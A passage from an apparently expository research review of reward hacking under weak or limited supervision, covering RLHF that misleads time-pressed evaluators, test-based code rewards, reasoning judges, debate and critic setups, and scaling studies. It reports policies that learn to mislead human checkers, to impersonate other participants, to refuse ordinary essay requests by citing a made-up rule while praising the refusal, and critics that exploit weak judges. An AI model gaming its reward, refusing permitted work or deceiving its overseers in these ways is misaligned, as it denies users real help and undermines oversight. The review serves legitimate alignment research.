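
The false positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same problems. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more errors, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise.

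### The dispute over the training set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) challenges these results, reporting major bugs in the training based on an examination of the code. The reward models for the questions received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check these shortened passages and found that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer. Given both problems, the policy could learn little except how to sound persuasive.

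The programming task had milder problems. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, the one that used the questions with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two options.

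In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn the task, but the new model or the new prompts must have helped make the hacking pattern disappear. In their summary, they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, but this run doesn't support so strong a claim. They also used no human evaluators, so their measurements wouldn't detect a policy that became more persuasive to people while its accuracy stayed at chance.

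Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limited information was deliberate, since people with little time can't check every answer against a long article. They also said that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software. The first reply is a reasonable defense of limiting the reward model, although Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention this choice. It is a poor defense of shortening the policy's input, because a supervisor's lack of time is no reason to withhold text from the model being trained.

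The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The human measurements also remain valid, because the evaluators had the passages and still accepted more wrong answers after training. But for the questions, we can't tell from the study how large the effect would be if training supplied the necessary information. The programming result is more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete, but nobody has repeated that experiment with the faults corrected.

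That result also suggests how ten minutes of checking can become less effective during training. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators couldn't follow them and had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite, but it was easier to reject because its clear structure made the error easy to find.

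### What is known about time, pay and expertise

Wen and colleagues kept the time limits fixed, so their study can't show how hacking changes when evaluators have more or less time. The evaluators also didn't supervise the training, since the rewards came from reward models and tests. No published study appears to have varied evaluators' time, pay or expertise while a model trained on their judgments.

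The reruns by Chandna and colleagues come close, by accident, to testing the effect of a supervisor's time, because a reward model without the passage resembles an evaluator with no time to read it. With the same model and prompts, giving the full passages to both the reward model and the policy raised final accuracy from about chance to 72%. Because both received the passages, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the better-informed supervisor.

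Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also used people with limited time. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics to play two roles, writing either correct solutions or wrong ones that would convince a small verifier model. As training went on, people became worse at judging the deliberately wrong solutions and better at judging those meant to be correct. Rewarding only correct final answers instead made the solutions hard for people to evaluate in the time they had. A supervisor can therefore need more time even when the reward is accurate and the policy isn't hacking it.

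Experiments on AI advice have varied how much time people have, although the AI in them doesn't learn from the people it advises. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to a sick alien, and randomly put some of them under time pressure. Those under pressure relied too heavily on the AI when its recommendation appeared before they had made their own decision. Showing the recommendation first did not have this effect on people who weren't under pressure.

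In an earlier experiment, 159 people completed alternating blocks with and without a timer. They changed their behavior when the timer first appeared, but not much when it went away. If evaluators behave similarly, those who have learned to check in a hurry won't necessarily become careful once they have more time.

Rushed people may not notice that they are relying more on AI advice. In a pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured this reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Average confidence was almost the same in both conditions, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5. These are raw averages, and the reliance measure includes good advice as well as bad. Still, developers shouldn't count on hurried evaluators to flag their own doubtful verdicts.

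More time helps supervisors in some cases and not in others, and how they use it may matter as much as how much they have. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people with more time were less swayed by the AI's suggestion. They also cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but still did worse on them. In other work they cite, people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. This resembles the setup in which the judge had to commit to its own answer first.

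There is even less evidence on pay. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) remarks that very high-quality work was easier to obtain on platforms where workers could easily be paid by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid per task, were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. The two groups were different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

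The same work found that its crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports about 70% agreement between ordinary annotators and domain experts, and about 64% between AI annotators and the experts. These figures suggest that expert supervision would differ considerably from ordinary supervision, but agreement on a fixed set of answers can't show how much hacking expert supervision would prevent.

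### Why catching more mistakes may not lower the final rate

To see what more time might do during training, suppose a policy writes 100 wrong answers. The mistake takes two minutes to find in 50 of them, five minutes in 30, and twenty minutes in 20. An evaluator with three minutes per answer accepts 50 of them and one with ten minutes accepts 20, so the extra time seems well worth it.

If the policy trains against the three-minute evaluator and can't find the right answers, the two-minute mistakes disappear. The other two kinds of mistake earn equal reward, so their ratio stays at three to two. The three-minute evaluator now accepts all 100 answers, and the ten-minute evaluator would accept 40, twice as many as before training. If the policy trains against the ten-minute evaluator, only the twenty-minute mistakes remain, and both evaluators accept all 100 answers. The extra time doesn't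 lower the final false positive rate, and the mistakes that remain are harder for a later auditor to catch.

But the careful evaluator initially accepts a fifth of the wrong answers instead of half, so the policy gets fewer rewards for mistakes and probably takes longer to settle on the kinds that are accepted. If it can sometimes solve the problems, it may learn to solve them more often in the meantime. Extra effort could therefore delay hacking and improve the policy even if the false positive rate ends up the same. The final rate falls only if the supervisor can catch every kind of mistake the policy can find.

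### More tests

The number of tests is an easy measure of effort, and two experiments have varied it during training. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward is a fair substitute for a student's ten-minute evaluation, since it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The full test suite, the gold standard, averaged 34 tests per problem and correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

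In a separate run that used the full suite as the reward, correctness improved and the evaluators' false positive rate rose much less. Going from 2 tests to 34 apparently prevented most of the harm, but this compares only two levels of effort. Because the full suite was both the reward and the gold standard in that run, the measured correctness couldn't reveal mistakes that the suite misses.

Zhang's experiment increased the number of tests per task even more, from about three to about a hundred, but this hardly improved the policy on new tasks. Training two other model families for 800 steps instead of 400 didn't make false positives more common, but for one of those families the test would probably not have detected a rise of four points.

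The results probably differ because the weak supervisors used different tests. Wen and colleagues deliberately picked the easiest tests, so a policy could score well across problems by writing programs that handle only simple inputs. The gaps in Zhang's original tests had no common pattern. Wen and colleagues also trained a larger model on harder problems.

Zhang's experiment also suggests concentrating effort on the tasks with the weakest tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed a larger set. On tasks with at least one such program, 46% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of all false positives, whereas adding the same number of tests to every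 task would waste most of the work. However, the audit requires a stronger set of tests to begin with, so it mainly saves the labor of examining and repairing the original tests.

New tests can be wrong too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models failed on the known correct solution. Training with these tests unchecked would penalize correct programs. A developer who has a correct solution can run each new test on it and discard those that fail. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used this check, along with a rule that new tests must follow from the stated task or established behavior, and strengthened 4,909 of 5,351 test suites that had been too lenient.

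On large projects, adding good tests can increase reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents three levels of visible tests and measured hacking with a fixed set of hidden ones. The richest level included tests of how features work together, about as difficult as the hidden tests. This helped on some tasks, but when the agents were writing a C compiler, the hacking gap grew by 25 percentage points. According to *SpecBench*, richer tests help an agent that could do the work but lacks the right signal, and can do harm when the work is too hard. The agents used the visible tests while working on a task, and their weights were not updated, so the result may not carry over to training.

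Reading code more carefully seems to be a poor substitute for running tests when the mistakes are subtle. In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang had two of the newer large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, look for false positives by reading alone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated false positives from correct programs with an AUC of about 0.89 on the small policy's programs, but only 0.62 on its own. It did about as badly on MiMo's programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the mistakes, not from judging its own work. GPT-5.6, at its highest reasoning setting, did somewhat better on the large models' programs, but still far worse than on the small policy's. That was a single session, but it showed no sign that more reasoning makes up for subtler mistakes.

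### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied how much a judge reasons during actual training. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the 0 to 9 scores given by their gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. They then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps.

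Judges that answered immediately all failed eventually. Most of the policies trained against them came to earn top scores from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, generally delayed this and let gold-standard scores peak higher, but didn't prevent it.

The gold standard's scores also rose with judges that reasoned first, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama policy was getting high scores with a trick. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on successful habits, the policy refused, cited a made-up platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used the same strategy in all 100 answers they inspected. The researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions to target the trick, but it still gave the refusals high scores. The policy also won about 90% of creative-writing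 comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges at three levels of effort, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per answer. Agreement with the gold standard, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 80 to 86 to 89. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high rewards fastest, and their gold scores suffered most. Gold scores were better with medium effort and, on average, best with high effort. These results fit the relation that Steinhardt asked for, with hacking falling as effort rises, but they don't establish it, because the gold standard also rewarded the fake refusals. A policy with a high gold score may have found a hack that works on both the judge it trained against and the gold-standard judge.

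The reasoning judges were especially likely to share the gold standard's weaknesses because they had learned by copying its reasoning. When judges learned to reason without those examples, policies hacked them in the ordinary way, and gold scores fell. The same happened with a 14-billion-parameter immediate judge that was given scoring guidelines from the gold standard, even though it agreed with the gold standard slightly more often than the high-effort judge did. So neither the amount of reasoning nor accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be the whole explanation.

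Raychev and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning, since their immediate judges usually led to better stories than their reasoning judges did. Policies may have exploited the gold standard in both studies, so neither settles whether a judge that reasons for longer is harder to hack. Liu and colleagues also needed as many machines for the reasoning judges as for the policy. Having judges compare answers in pairs took about six times longer than having them score answers one at a time, and the policy trained by the reasoning judge still learned to insert false instructions and praise itself.

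In the example with minutes, the mistakes that survive more checking are the ones that take longer to find. The tangled programs that fooled the students fit this description, but the fake refusals don't, because a person would notice within seconds that there was no essay. A quick look by someone with different weaknesses would have helped more against this hack than another thousand tokens of reasoning from the judge.

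## Supervisors helped by a critic or a debate

A supervisor can also get help from a model as capable as the policy. A teacher with a few minutes per page could ask a classmate as good at sums as the pupil to look for mistakes, then check only the line the classmate points to. In training, the helper is usually another copy of the policy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue before a human judge in a zero-sum game. The paper compares this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program replies with its best countermove and the two play to the end, the novice only has to count the score.

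This matters for Steinhardt's question because the critic improves whenever the policy does. Let R be the returns to better supervision, meaning the rise in capability that one extra unit of supervisor skill offsets. A critic keeps hacking constant if each added unit of capability improves the supervisor's verdicts as much as 1/R units of skill would. For each unit of capability, the critic must therefore contribute the equivalent of a quarter of a unit of skill if R is 4, and two units if R is 0.5.

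### What has to hold

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say we can learn where this is true only from experiments. It requires the critic to find real mistakes and the teacher to recognize them, as a version of the earlier worked example shows. Suppose a policy has learned to fool a teacher, who now accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If a critic points to a real mistake in three quarters of the wrong answers, and the teacher recognizes the mistake in 80% of those cases, the teacher then accepts only 32% of wrong answers.

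But a critic rewarded for winning will attack right answers too. If the teacher believes 10% of these false objections, the share of right answers accepted falls only to 72%, and the verdicts are useful again. If the teacher believes 60% of them, the share falls to 32%, and the verdicts are as worthless as they were without the critic. So the critic helps only if it finds real mistakes and the supervisor is more likely to believe in a real mistake than an invented one.

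Some evidence suggests that critics can keep finding mistakes as models improve. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarize passages and criticize summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with the models' help. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but were also better at criticizing their own. However, the models seemed able to detect flaws that they didn't describe, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. The models had also learned by imitating people, so their training gave them no incentive to hide their mistakes.

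A policy trained to win a debate has an incentive to argue dishonestly if that helps it win. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, describes how a dishonest debater can win with *obfuscated arguments*, in which the opponent can only guess where the flaw is. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but can't give the judge a specific line to check. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to this problem among the things debate still needs, along with good human input and guarantees that training explores enough strategies.

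### Training a critic together with the policy

Earlier attempts to train debaters had modest results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training debaters raised a judge's accuracy on reading questions by about 4%. Kenton and colleagues instead asked whether a critic would stop a policy from hacking its judge.

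Kenton and colleagues used a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed, as the judge. The policy wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. A copy of the policy then read the solution and wrote a critique, limited to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes accepted the answer, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards from both roles updated the same model. Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts, and they accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver becomes more accurate.

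With the judge alone, the reward rose while accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text impersonating another participant. With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth held up for much longer, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the impersonation didn't appear.

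Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% when the policy trained on the true answers. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the judge's errors had cost. The 45% is approximate, because it pools three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic, but only one with true answers. The two-point gain is also less important than the stability, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

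Some of this stability might come from slower learning. For the debates, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so at any given step the solver had probably been under less optimization pressure than in the runs with the judge alone. But when they compared earlier and later versions of the two players, neither had improved consistently after about 40% of training, which suggests that the debates had mostly settled. A run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate would show how much the critic contributed.

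Other attempts to help the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy hacked it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly when the policy had to present its work in short numbered steps.

### A weakened judge and an extra round

In the experiment closest to Steinhardt's question, Kenton and colleagues varied the judge. They turned off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This reduces effort more than skill, in the terms used earlier, because the model is the same.

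Without a critic, the policy hacked the weakened judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal by the solver slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as the full judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal didn't help the full judge, whose performance was already holding up. The extra round of debate therefore largely made up for the weakened judge's missing reasoning. This is unusually direct evidence that one kind of supervision can replace another, but a comparison of only two levels of judge can't establish how much debate is needed to offset a given loss of reasoning.

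The weakened judge with a rebuttal started out less correlated with the truth than the full judge with a critique, but the two correlations declined at similar rates. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how well accuracy lasts may depend more on the correlation's rate of decline than on its level. Suppose one judge starts at a correlation of 0.5 and loses 0.05 every hundred steps, while another starts at 0.7 and loses 0.2. The first judge's correlation reaches zero after 1,000 steps, and the second's after only 350. The suggestion fits the equation from Rad and colleagues, in which fixed errors usually only slow learning, and learning was slower with the weakened judge. But it comes from comparing a few curves on one task.

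The debates with the weakened judge were poorly argued. The critic often bluffed, and the solver answered with emphasis and accusations. Yet after the rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues also instructed both players to mislead the weakened judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's peak accuracy stayed roughly the same, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

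### Critics that exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without the word limits, the critic's responses grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer responses. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players, partly because the critic can adapt its attack to a solution that is already fixed. A limit of 150 words prevented the collapse, but a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

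A further test suggests that the critic has more difficulty persuading the judge than finding mistakes. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also found a critic exploiting its judge, but with a different effect on the solver. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the harder problems in the public MATH dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In the shorter version of their debate, the critic responded once. The longer version added a rebuttal from the solver and a final reply from the critic.

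The solver's accuracy rose throughout, and under the Llama judge both versions did better than the judge alone and worse than training on true answers. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. The same thing happened more slowly when a copy of the 30-billion-parameter model was the judge.

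Accuracy can rise under such a judge if it rejects wrong answers even more often than right ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct only 35% of the time, but a right answer still gets four times the reward of a wrong one on average, so training still favors right answers. The fooled fraction would also fail to reveal this kind of hacking, but the Matthews correlation would reveal it.

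Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration. They used one random seed and one dataset, and worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the judge alone. Accuracy rose even with the judge alone, so there was no collapse for a critic to prevent. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and believe that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Both experiments indicate that a trained critic will exploit a weak judge if the rules allow it, but how much this harms the solver remains unclear.

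### When a critic improves a judge's verdicts

Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge it advises. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any models. A stronger model wrote an answer, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model from the same family gave the verdict. The paper tested five pairings of models on programming and logic puzzles, and a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge*, added three on mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, with 1 being perfect.

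| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer alone | With the writer's defense | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5, 122 / 35 billion | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss, 120 / 20 billion | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
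| Mathematics | Qwen3.5, 35 billion / Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5, 122 / 35 billion | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss, 120 / 20 billion | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5, 35 billion / Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in five of eight pairings, because they compare full debate with a judge that hears only the writer's defense. On mathematics, every judge did worse with that defense than with the answer alone. Compared with a judge that sees only the answer, debate clearly helped in four pairings, and the gain for the gpt-oss models on mathematics disappears. In the original five successes, debate reduced the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed the share of correct answers that judges rejected. Rebuttals added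 almost nothing, as with the full-strength judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successes from the failures in the original five pairings. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In a sample of correct verdicts on programming problems, the smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Each pairing met both conditions or neither, so the five pairings can't show which condition matters more.

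These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose weakened judge gained the most from extra debate. But that judge had lost its reasoning and its critic had not, so the critic had a large advantage. In the programming failures, the critic was no better than the judge. The gap between critic and judge can therefore matter even if the gap between policy and judge has little effect of its own, as the judge account holds.

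A judge can become more accurate just by following a better critic, without evaluating the answers well itself. On the programming problems, *When does debate help a weak judge* reports that the larger Qwen judge judged 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap exists because critics err on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly adopted the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check for themselves. Such deference works when the critic's goal is accuracy, as it was here, where the critic could agree with the answer and earned nothing for winning, but a critic trained to win could exploit it.

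### Whether the critic needs training too

Kenton and colleagues report that critics with fixed weights did no better than no critic, and conclude that the critic must learn along with the solver. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 difficult questions and 50 critiques of each solution, and the researchers selected the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference. A rebuttal helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

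The amount of optimization pressure may explain the disagreement. Selecting the best of 20 solutions moves a policy by only about 2 nats, whereas hacking began at 5 to 16 nats in two of Wang's pairings. An untrained critic also has blind spots, but a policy may need much longer to find them. Best-of-n selection treats every question separately, so it can't find a trick that works on all of them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say their data were too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

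*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tested a wider range of optimization pressure in a toy experiment, where a weak judge had to classify a picture from 4 of its 36 patches. When a single player named a class and chose the patches to support it, stronger optimization reduced the accuracy of the named class on all six sets of pictures, by between 3.1% and 22.8%. When an opponent chose half the patches, accuracy stayed level. But training the judge on patches chosen by the players removed most of the benefit of having an opponent, because the judge then knew what kind of evidence to expect. A critic may therefore help a judge that can keep learning less than it helps a frozen one.

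### Debates before human judges

People may gain more from debates than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single advocate left it at about 50%. Among AI judges given no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

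Human judges have exploitable habits as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so rhetoric that hasn't been screened this way may have a smaller average effect. But training would apply a similar filter, because it reinforces whatever wins. Neither study trained debaters on people's verdicts, so neither shows how far a critic would learn to exploit such habits, or whether a word limit would restrain it as it did with Flash Lite.

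## Whether larger models game more in controlled experiments

A critic that improves along with the policy is most valuable if more capable policies hack more, but there is little evidence so far that they do. Gao and colleagues found almost the same overoptimization in policies of two sizes, and Wang's larger policy mostly fooled its judges later than the smaller one did. Other experiments have covered a wider range of sizes, but their results conflict even on whether larger policies hack more or less.

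### How capability can raise or lower hacking

A more capable model can find more ways to exploit a weak supervisor and can make wrong answers look more convincing, which raises the share of its wrong answers that the supervisor accepts. But it also gives fewer wrong answers, because it can solve more tasks correctly and earn the reward without tricks.

Suppose a weaker and a stronger policy each answer 100 problems. The supervisor accepts 80% of right answers from both, but it accepts 40% of the weaker policy's wrong answers and 70% of the stronger policy's.

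| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy, same problems | Stronger policy, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 14 | 49 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 54% | 18% | 67% |

On the same problems, each wrong answer from the stronger policy is more likely to fool the supervisor, but the stronger policy gives so many fewer wrong answers that the supervisor accepts only half as many. This advantage disappears if developers give the stronger policy problems that are as hard for it as the old ones were for the weaker policy. An experiment can therefore show that capability reduces hacking if the tasks stay fixed, or that it increases hacking if the tasks get harder.

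### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Steinhardt also co-wrote the first systematic study of how hacking changes with capability, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The researchers trained small neural networks in four simulations. The networks drove some of the cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules for a city modeled on Austin, Texas, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and played the Atari game Riverraid. A simulation can compute the true reward directly, so the researchers didn't need a fallible judge to estimate it, although they still had to decide what the true reward should be.

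They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained the networks only on those. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. Others replaced a goal with a related one, such as average speed instead of commute time. One measured speed only near where cars merge.

The researchers then changed the width and depth of the networks, which varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Three of these cases came from traffic, one from the pandemic and one from insulin. The other four cases did not show this pattern. One Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks that flew better also scored more points in the actual game. However, some networks found a bug that froze the plane at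 the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

Whether all five cases count as hacking depends on the choice of true reward. In the diabetes case, Pan and colleagues took the patient's expenses as the true reward. Larger networks protected the patient better but used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than the $1,350 emergency visits it prevented. A patient who could afford the insulin would probably prefer the larger network's treatment.

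They also varied capability in three other ways, each in a single simulation:

- **Training steps.** In Riverraid, longer training kept raising the proxy reward, while the true reward rose at first and then fell.
- **Action resolution.** In traffic, they rounded the network's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.
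- **Observation noise.** In the pandemic, more testing gave the network a clearer view of infections. The true reward tended to fall slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy.

Only longer training reproduced the full pattern, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. This happened with a Riverraid proxy that larger networks had not exploited, so a policy that doesn't hack at any size tested can still start hacking when it trains for longer. This is a good reason to treat capability and optimization pressure as separate variables.

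### Sudden changes in behavior

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the networks passed a certain size, a change Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

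An example with invented numbers shows how stopping can raise the average speed while lengthening the average trip. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 25 meters per second and cover a kilometer in 40 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 meters per second, and the average speed rises to 28.6 even though one car isn't moving. Those 20 drivers cover the kilometer in 33 seconds, but if the last driver waits ten minutes, the average trip time rises to 60 seconds.

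There is little middle ground between merging and stopping, so behavior plausibly flips once a network can find and carry out the stopping strategy. A developer who had tested only smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. Measuring the benefit of better supervision below such a threshold would also not show what happens above it.

The proxy in the highway case was unusually bad, because this was the only case examined in which the proxy and true rewards were negatively correlated. But hacking also occurred where the correlation was strongly positive, so a strong positive correlation does not guarantee safety.

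Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing each network's actions with those of a small trusted network. In the highway case, three such detectors separated acceptable from problematic networks with AUCs of only 0.53, 0.55 and 0.71. Every detector they tested had an AUC below 0.6 in at least one case.

### Three policy sizes under one weak judge

Unlike the networks in those simulations, which knew nothing before training, language models start with a great deal of knowledge, and larger ones can often do the task already. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. For each question, a judge received a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as whether the answer mentions a particular treatment. The reward was the weighted share of criteria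 that the judge marked as met.

As a gold standard they used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each of two judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones before training. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% in both fields. Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

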